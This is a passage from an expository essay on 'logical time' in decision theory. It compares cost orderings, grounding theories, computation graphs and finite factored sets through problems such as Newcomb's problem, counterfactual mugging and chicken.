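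A commenter on the post partly defends the agent who got $1,000. Her theory cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, and an inconsistent predictor might prove anything about her, so perhaps she is right to take both boxes. He still finds it worrying that PA proves that taking one box would yield $0, and not that it would yield $1,000,000. If she were just unsure about the predictor, one would expect PA to prove neither, much as Eisenstat expected PA to leave the payoff open in his first counterexample.

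Weaker predictions, made without proofs, cause a milder form of the same problem. Demski notes that a predictor who doesn't run the agent's program has some chance of being wrong, so the agent's actual decision always adds a little information. This keeps the order free of loops, since the prediction and the decision are distinct facts and the prediction is plainly earlier, but it is still unsafe for the agent to hold the prediction fixed. In transparent Newcomb, for example, agents who take one box do far better on average even if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

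### Two copies of one program

Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives $5 and the other receives nothing. Their moves are tied in the ordering on any measure, because they are outputs of the same computation. The rule covers only facts that come before or after the agent's decision in the ordering, so it doesn't cover the other copy's move, even though no other fact depends more closely on the agent's own move.

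Her decision depends on how she treats a tie in the ordering. If she holds the other copy's move fixed, she gains by defecting whatever that move is, and both copies end up with $1 each. If she lets it change with her own, she compares $3 for cooperating with $1 for defecting, and cooperates.

Breaking the tie by a single step makes matters worse. Suppose the first program takes 100 steps and the second, otherwise identical, takes 101. The second program holds the first one's move fixed and defects. The first program treats the second one's move as open, but if it correctly predicts that move, it finds that the second will defect whatever the first does. So it defects too, and each gets $1. Requiring a minimum difference in step count leaves such pairs unordered, so the ordering again gives no guidance.

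*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* deals with copies without ranking them. An agent starts from the action that causal decision theory recommends, then searches for a likely match between her own algorithm and others in the situation. Two algorithms count as equivalent if someone can construct the equivalence. For two programs that differ only in their variable names, a list matching the variables would be enough, however much compute either one takes to run.

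Demski suggests a way for the copies to cooperate that does rely on logical time. An agent can predict how a game will go by working out smaller, similar games, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These smaller games are in her logical past, so she can respond to them as if they were earlier rounds. For example, she might copy what the other player did with slightly less thinking time. If both players follow this strategy and cooperate when they have the least time to think, they will also cooperate at every higher level of thinking time, even though they meet only once.

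But Demski points out that repeated play allows almost any outcome, including one in which the players nearly always defect. An agent that counts only the payoff from its present decision also has no reason to set a good example for players at higher levels. Demski observes that agents based on logical induction reason this way, and do worse even in the one decision they care about.

### A digit of π as the coin

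Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8. Because the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100 and says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given her $10,000, provided she is someone who pays when the digit is even.

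Suppose that her decision takes a billion steps. A program can find the 10,000th digit in far fewer, so the digit comes before her decision and she holds it fixed. Paying then costs $100 and brings nothing, so she refuses. For the trillionth digit, every known method takes more than a trillion steps, so the digit comes after her decision. If she gives even and odd equal probability, being a person who pays is worth

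0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and she pays. Nobody thinks that paying could change a digit of π. Placing the digit later only stops her from treating it as settled, even though the predictor has told her what it is.

Her answer therefore depends on both the digit and how long she thinks. An agent who decides in a thousand steps would pay for the 10,000th digit too. This agrees with a view in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* that an agent should pay if it is too weak to compute the digit and refuse if it finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1. But the same notes raise a difficulty, which is that if the weak agent had to write a program for a stronger agent, it would write one that pays.

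*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses the millionth digit to show why a quick agent who follows the cost rule would not want its slower successor to follow it too. The quick agent has to decide whether its successor pays if asked. Choosing "pays" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits it cannot compute will accept.

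No other cutoff would solve this. *Notes on logical priors* argues that a good agent should pay in the mugging but still compute the digit if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. If the bet pays $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly, she should work out the digit and rely on it, but to pay in the mugging she must leave the same digit open. Her thinking time and the computation needed to find the digit can be the same in both problems, so a rule that compares only those two amounts must treat the digit the same way in both.

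In the notes' proposal, the agent chooses a program to run instead of choosing an action directly. She considers two theories, PA plus the axiom that the digit is even and PA plus the axiom that it is odd, one of which is inconsistent. She draws random valid proofs from them, with a probability that depends on length, and keeps those that show what payoff would follow from running a given program. The probability of each payoff is the share of these proofs that lead to it. "Pay if asked" then does well because it gains $10,000 under one theory and loses only $100 under the other. "Compute the digit and bet accordingly" does well under both. Using proof length as a weight instead of a cutoff removes the abrupt change between paying and refusing. But the method compares the lengths of proofs that lead from an action to a payoff, so it is open to Eisenstat's first counterexample, where the wrong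 payoff has a much shorter proof in the bounded version.

The mugging also requires the predictor to work out what she would have done if the digit had been odd. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor does this by finding the part of her program that computes the digit's parity, replacing the result with the opposite one, and running the rest. An agent who tries to pay only when the digit is the one that brings a reward fails this test, because the edited program receives the other parity and doesn't pay.

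A commenter asks whether the agent should still pay if the predictor uses the number 0 instead of a digit of π, and how anyone would compute what she would do if 0 were odd. He concludes that even the digit has no objective answer, because the result depends on how the predictor's program makes the change. The reply is that a digit of π affects little else that she knows, so one can find where it enters her reasoning and change it there, whereas the parity of 1 affects much more of her reasoning. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* also objects that if the agent checks the digit herself, the case in which she finds the opposite parity may be undefined, since a correct check would reveal the true one.

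A fact is hard to edit when much else relies on it. The cost rule seems to draw the same distinction, since under it she refuses for 0 and pays for a sufficiently remote digit, but it measures only how much computation a fact takes. The product 417 × 596 takes far less computation than the trillionth digit of π, yet a predictor could change it in her program almost as easily, because she uses it for almost nothing else.

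### The advantage of being early

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose a crash costs each driver $100. If only one swerves, that driver loses $10 to the other, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything.

Suppose one driver in a game of chicken decides to go straight after ten steps, while the other thinks for a million. The slower driver can work out the faster one's choice and treats it as fixed. She loses $10 by swerving and $100 by going straight, so she swerves. The faster driver wins $10 because she decided without waiting to predict her opponent's choice. Demski observes that agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time, but that in games like chicken an agent may prefer to be earlier.

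*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* traces Drescher's problem to a bargaining game with the same feature. A human and an agent who can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. If the human writes 9, an agent who foresees this and treats it as fixed does best by writing 1. A human who knows how the agent reasons can therefore get $9 without being able to simulate anything.

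An agent with plenty of computing power could respond by committing to a policy early in logical time. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a 2018 post by Chris Leong, describes an agent who does this whenever it raises her expected payoff, so that even predictors with little computing power can predict what she will do. In the first example above, she could commit to taking one box within 100,000 steps, so that the predictor can work this out in its million steps. She can still use her remaining steps on other matters.

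Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, develops this idea with a logical inductor. The agent chooses a policy using the inductor's probabilities from an early day, and follows that policy after learning more. On that day the agent does not know what the predictor will do, so it can still believe that the prediction varies with its choice. This gives the right answer in Agent Simulates Predictor. However, an inductor's earliest probabilities may be chaotic, and Demski asks whether there is a principled way to choose how early a day to use.

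Chicken gives a further reason for caution. If both drivers try to decide first, both may commit to going straight before either has considered the other, and lose $100 each. An agent who always commits early does well against opponents who wait to see what she does, but badly against others who also commit early.

### What the agent and the predictor share

Nate Soares denies that a long calculation controls a shorter one, but he still takes one box. In his example, one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets based on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. Soares finds it odd to say that the longer calculation caused the first person's bet. The two calculations share a step, and its result affects both the bet and the longer calculation.

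Soares thinks of himself in the same way. A simple decision algorithm, which he follows and which the predictor reasoned about correctly, controls the contents of the boxes. His whole train of thought when he faces the boxes is a long calculation that the predictor never ran, and it does not control the contents. A predictor could know how many boxes he would take without knowing what he would draw on a whiteboard, because his choice of boxes uses only the algorithm, which is a small part of him.

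This is consistent with the cost order, in which a longer calculation does not influence a shorter one, but it changes what counts as the agent's decision. If D is the output of the simple algorithm and takes 10,000 steps, it comes before a prediction that takes a million, even if she uses a billion steps on the problem in total. Under the rule, she then takes one box, provided she lets the simple algorithm make the choice. If she first simulates the predictor and chooses based on the result, her decision again depends on the longer calculation.

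Whether the $1,000 result shows a fault depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. Anyone who agrees with Schwarz that taking both boxes is rational will find no fault here with the order or the rule. Someone who thinks the agent should leave with the million could blame her for deciding too late. That explanation works for Agent Simulates Predictor, because she could have settled her policy sooner, but not for the ordinary bet and the mugging, where the same agent has to treat the same digit in two ways.

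The problem is mostly with the rule. The order correctly ranks the prediction as taking fewer steps than the decision, but an agent following the rule infers from this that the decision has no bearing on the prediction. Without that inference, the order would still rank facts by difficulty, but it wouldn't show which ones an agent should hold fixed, which is what logical time was meant to do.

Soares's version saves the inference by choosing D more carefully, but knowing how much computation each calculation takes is not enough to choose the right one. Checking whether 5 divides 1331 is easier than checking whether 7 does, because it only requires looking at the last digit. The longer calculation may include that check, but the first person's bet does not depend on it. Finding the step that the two calculations share requires looking at what each one uses.

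## Orderings built from dependence itself

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of priority in the *Posterior Analytics*. Things prior for us are closer to perception, so we tend to learn them first. Things prior in nature explain other things, even if we learn them last. One of his examples is that the planets do not twinkle. An observer can infer from this that they are near, but on Aristotle's account their nearness explains why they don't twinkle, so it is prior in nature. If all and only near things fail to twinkle, each fact follows from the other in one step, and proof length doesn't show which fact explains the other. The same problem arises for Eisenstat's agent, since her action and the success of her search each follow quickly from the other.

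Aristotle separates proofs that something is so from proofs of why it is so. PhilPapers' *mathematical explanation* traces the study of explanatory mathematical proofs back at least to this distinction. Ordering facts by computational cost or proof length is closer to what Aristotle calls priority for us, because it ranks facts by how hard they are to settle.

The Bohemian logician Bernard Bolzano (1781–1848) developed the distinction for mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* (2007), he believed that some truths are objectively the grounds of others, and that this order usually differs from the order in which people come to know them. An axiom can even be less convincing than the theorems it grounds, in which case people accept it because it implies theorems they already believe and nothing they consider false.

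Bolzano could not define grounding, so he described its properties. No truth grounds itself, no two truths ground each other, and some truths have no grounds. He conjectured that in mathematics the grounds of a truth are never more complex than the truth itself, and are the most general truths from which one can deduce it. Ordering by generality puts the law *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* before all its instances, whereas ordering by proof length puts a few short instances before the law. Bolzano knew that his conditions could conflict, and they might here if the law counts as more complex than 0 + 0 = 0 + 0.

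In a note, he wondered whether grounding might just be the ordering that lets one deduce the most truths from the fewest simple premises. *Simplicity and Economy in Bolzano’s Theory of Grounding* (2016) discusses simplicity and economy as separate principles. Economy is a property of a whole system of truths, not of the proof of one fact. Adding 6288 + 1048 = 7336 as an axiom gives that sum a one-line proof, but makes the system less economical, because it adds a premise and no new theorems. Economy therefore counts against moving a theorem to the front of a cost order by making it an axiom. It also ignores the length of the deductions, so two systems with ten simple axioms each and the same theorems are equally economical, even if the proofs are a thousand times longer in one of them.

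### Complexity without cost

Poggiolesi's *On defining the notion of complete and immediate formal grounding* (2016) defines complexity exactly for statements built with "and", "or" and "not". Basic statements and their negations have complexity 0. "A and B", "A or B" and their negations each have the complexity of A plus that of B plus 1. The double negation of A has the complexity of A plus 1.

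A collection of truths M then grounds a truth A completely and immediately if it meets three conditions:

1. A follows from M.
2. The negation of A follows from the negations of all the statements in M, sometimes with the help of one further truth, which Poggiolesi calls a robust condition.
3. The statements in M, together with any robust condition, are the parts of A one level down in complexity, each either as it stands or negated.

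This definition handles the AND gate well. Let *q* again be the number of odd primes below a billion, which is odd. The statement "*q* is odd and 4 is odd" is false, so the truth that needs a ground is its negation. The ground is "4 is not odd", with "*q* is odd" as the robust condition. If 4 is not odd, then *q* and 4 are not both odd. If 4 were odd, they would both be odd, but only because *q* is, so "*q* is odd" has a role in the definition without being a ground.

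Complexity in this sense has little to do with how much computation a statement takes to verify. "*q* is odd" and "1 + 1 = 2" are both basic statements, so both have complexity 0, although the first takes a long calculation to check. A thousand copies of "1 + 1 = 2" joined by "and" have complexity 999 but are easy to prove. The measure is closest to the ordering produced by taking every truth as an axiom, which ranks truths by their own length.

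A ground can also be much harder to prove than what it grounds. When both parts of an "or" statement are true, Poggiolesi counts both as its grounds. So "*q* is odd" is one of the grounds of "*q* is odd or 4 is even", which has a proof of a few lines that doesn't involve primes. Other philosophers, including Kit Fine, also count either part alone as a full ground, so "*q* is odd" is a ground on their view too.

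The definition does not order basic statements, so it does not help with the XOR gate or with sums and products. In *Mathematical explanations* (2023), a later work on whole mathematical proofs, Poggiolesi finds that the proofs people regard as explanatory move from conceptually simpler assumptions to a more complex conclusion. Complexity here again depends on the concepts involved rather than the number of steps.

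### Computation graphs

Grounding orders statements by their form, but many facts in decision theory are outputs of programs, whose steps can be ordered by which results each step uses. A computation graph has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. Step B comes after step A if a path of arrows leads from A to B. *Against Time in Agent Models* recommends describing agents with such graphs instead of a single timeline, because a timeline cannot put two steps in order while leaving both unordered with respect to a third.

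Mergesort, a standard sorting program, splits a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the results by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. On the list 4, 1, 3, 2 it makes five comparisons.

- In the left half it compares 4 with 1 and gets 1, 4.
- In the right half it compares 3 with 2 and gets 2, 3.
- In the merge it compares 1 with 2, then 4 with 2, then 4 with 3, and gets 1, 2, 3, 4.

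Neither half uses the other's result, so the first two comparisons are unordered, and both come before the merge.

Counting the comparisons that each comparison depends on, including itself, gives each one a cost. The five comparisons then have costs of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Each comparison has a higher cost than those it depends on, so the costs satisfy Lamport's Clock Condition for structural dependence. Like Lamport's clocks, they can also order unrelated comparisons. When mergesort sorts eight numbers, the first comparison in the left half has a lower cost than a merge comparison in the right half, although neither depends on the other.

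Insertion sort produces the same sorted list by taking the numbers one at a time and moving each leftwards into place among those already sorted. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, it first gets 1, 4. It then compares 3 with 4 and with 1, and gets 1, 3, 4. Finally, it compares 2 with 4, 3 and 1. It compares 3 with 4 before it compares 2 with 3, because it has to place 3 before it can compare 2 with the number in that position. Mergesort makes these two comparisons in the reverse order, since it sorts 2 and 3 before the merge compares 3 with 4.

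The order is therefore a property of the program, not of the function it computes. This helps when the programs are known, because a graph can show which check the bet in Soares's example uses. But the two people in that example use different calculators, with no arrow between them in the graph, so someone has to recognise that a step in one calculator computes the same thing as a step in the other.

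The graph of a single run also omits steps that would have happened if an earlier result had been different, such as the divisor program's later tests of 30, so it does not show counterfactual dependence. When one parallel process overwrites a database entry while another reads it, timing determines whether the second gets the old value or the new one. A commenter on *Against Time in Agent Models* objects that ordinary causal models, whose arrows are fixed in advance, do not capture this dependence on timing.

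Proofs can supply a dependence graph for facts that are not outputs of any particular program. A commenter on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* suggests choosing a reference theorem prover and drawing arrows to each theorem from the statements used directly in the prover's first proof of it. Supposing a theorem false would then change only the theorems its arrows lead to. If the prover finds shortest proofs first, here too each theorem costs more than the statements it depends on.

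The commenter saw two problems with this. First, the graph has no place for false statements, and a prover that starts from a false supposition soon proves everything. Second, a general law need not come after its instances. PA proves *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* by induction, without using the instance 417 + 596 = 596 + 417. If someone supposes this instance false, the graph leaves the law unchanged, even though the instance would then be a counterexample.

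### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets, which he discusses with Filan in the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, defines "before" without arrows. He wants the theory to handle copies and summaries, such as an agent's simplified model of what she is about to do. In a graph, a variable and its copy are separate points, and one has to decide which of them each arrow leaves from. Garrabrant instead identifies a variable with the information it carries, so two exact copies are one variable.

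The theory starts with a finite set of possibilities. A variable divides the set into parts, one for each of its values. A factorization is a collection of variables, called factors, each with at least two values, such that choosing one value for every factor always picks out exactly one possibility.

Take two coin tosses, X and Z, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. There are four possibilities, and X and Z are factors because their values together pick out exactly one. Let Y = X xor Z, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it, so

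history(X) = {X}, history(Z) = {Z}, history(Y) = {X, Z}.

One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also has at least one more factor. X and Z are therefore both strictly before Y, and neither is before the other. X and Z are also orthogonal, which means their histories have no factor in common.

A history includes every factor that could matter, even if a program rarely needs to read them all. For a string of five independent bits, the history of "are all five bits 0?" contains all five. A program that reads 10000 from the left can stop after the first bit, and the graph of that run would show only that bit.

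The order depends on the factorization. X and Y together also determine which of the four possibilities holds, so they could serve as the factors instead. Z would then be X xor Y, with history {X, Y}, and would come after Y rather than before it.

Statistics can sometimes show which factorization is right. Factors should be independent, and Garrabrant proves that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every assignment of probabilities that makes the factors independent. Suppose X is 1 in 60% of trials and Z is 1 in 70%, independently of X. Then Y is 1 in 46% of trials overall but in only 30% of those where X is 1, so X and Y are not independent and cannot both be factors. If both coins are fair, however, Y is 1 half the time whatever X is, and the data fit either choice. Garrabrant tells Filan that in his theory a probability of exactly one half is a special coincidence,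 and that inferring an order from data makes most sense when one can repeat a trial very many times.

In an online discussion of the theory, someone asked about the Game of Life, in which simple rules update a grid of cells at each step, and whether another factorization could put a later step before an earlier one. Garrabrant agreed that a large computation of this kind has an enormous number of factorizations, each of which defines "before" differently.

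The same person raised a case in which Bob knows both X and Z and tells Alice only X. Alice's knowledge comes from Bob's, but its history is {X} and the history of his is {X, Z}, so hers comes first. Here this ordering disagrees with physical time, with causality and with what is computed from what. When asked what a scientist could then conclude from it, Garrabrant said he had no great answer and that this was not a good sign.

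He did offer some partial answers. If X is before Y, a reasoner is more likely to know X without Y than Y without X. Any variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so whatever is useless for learning about Y is useless for learning about X. These conclusions concern what one can learn from what, and they don't show that Y depends on X.

A machine that Garrabrant describes in the discussion shows the same mismatch within one computation. It has two cells, and at each step it keeps the first and replaces the second with the xor of the two. If the cells start as X and Z, the second cell holds Z, then Y (the xor of X and Z), then Z again. The machine computes the final Z from Y, but in the theory it is the same variable as the original Z, which comes before Y.

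### Facts with only one value

A settled mathematical fact has the same value in every possibility, so the question of whether 6288 + 1048 = 7336 does not divide the set of possibilities. No factor is needed to determine the answer, so its history is empty. The empty set is contained in every history, which puts this fact before everything that varies. But every settled fact has an empty history, including 2 + 1 = 3 and the trillionth digit of π, so the theory cannot order these facts among themselves.

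One way to introduce variation is to change the inputs. Let *a* and *b* be whole numbers whose parities vary independently. The parity of *a* × *b* then has the parities of *a* and *b* in its history, so it comes after them. If *b* is fixed at 4, the product is always even, so its parity has an empty history and comes before the parity of *a*. The cost order also puts "4*q* is odd" before "*q* is odd", but because it is easier to settle. However, varying the inputs orders functions, and *q* is a single number.

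The other way is to vary the answer and include possibilities in which *q* is even. Whoever does this must decide whether *p*, the number of all primes below a billion, is still *q* + 1 in those possibilities. If it is, "*p* is even" and "*q* is odd" are true in exactly the same cases, so they are one variable. That seems right for the XOR gate. If *p* may differ from *q* + 1, the two could be separate factors, and changing one would not change the other. Choosing the set of possibilities therefore already determines much of what depends on what.

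The set must also be finite, but arithmetic has infinitely many facts. The bits after the tenth are enough to determine whether an infinite string of bits contains finitely many 1s, and so are the bits after the millionth or any other position. No bit belongs to all these collections, so there is no smallest collection to serve as the history.

### The four requirements

The candidates compare with the cost order as follows on the requirements for an ordering of logical facts. Cost here means the number of symbols in a fact's shortest proof.

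| Requirement | Cost order | Computation graph | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that others depend on come first | Only for steps within a shortest proof | Yes for structural dependence, not for counterfactual | Yes for factors, but a result can come before its input |
| No cycles | Yes | Yes, within one run | Yes for "strictly before" |
| Unrelated facts stay unordered | No | Yes | Yes, unless one never varies |
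| Harmless changes leave the order alone | No | New variable names do, a new algorithm does not | Rewording does, a new factorization does not |

Merging steps that compute the same thing can create cycles in a graph. Suppose an agent predicts her own move and uses the prediction in choosing it. The prediction comes before the move, but if the two count as one step, that step comes before itself. Garrabrant avoids this by treating the prediction as a coarser version of her full computation, and a coarser version never comes later than the detailed one. He points out that a prediction of herself that she can inspect has to leave something out, because her whole computation cannot fit inside a part of itself and because she could do the opposite of what she sees.

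Different variables can still tie in a factored set. "The tosses differ" and "both tosses are 1" have the same history, {X, Z}, so neither is strictly before the other. The order also doesn't always show what would change under a supposition. If Y had been different, either X or Z would have been different, but the histories don't determine which.

These differences change the outcome in Agent Simulates Predictor. If the agent runs the predictor's program and uses the result, the prediction comes before her decision in the computation graph. If she holds earlier steps fixed, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as she does under the cost rule, even though the graph correctly records which step used which. In a factored set that contains only possibilities where the prediction is correct, her move and the prediction are the same variable. Supposing that she takes one box then means supposing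 that the predictor foresaw it, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. She gets this result only because the modeler left out the possibilities where the predictor is wrong.
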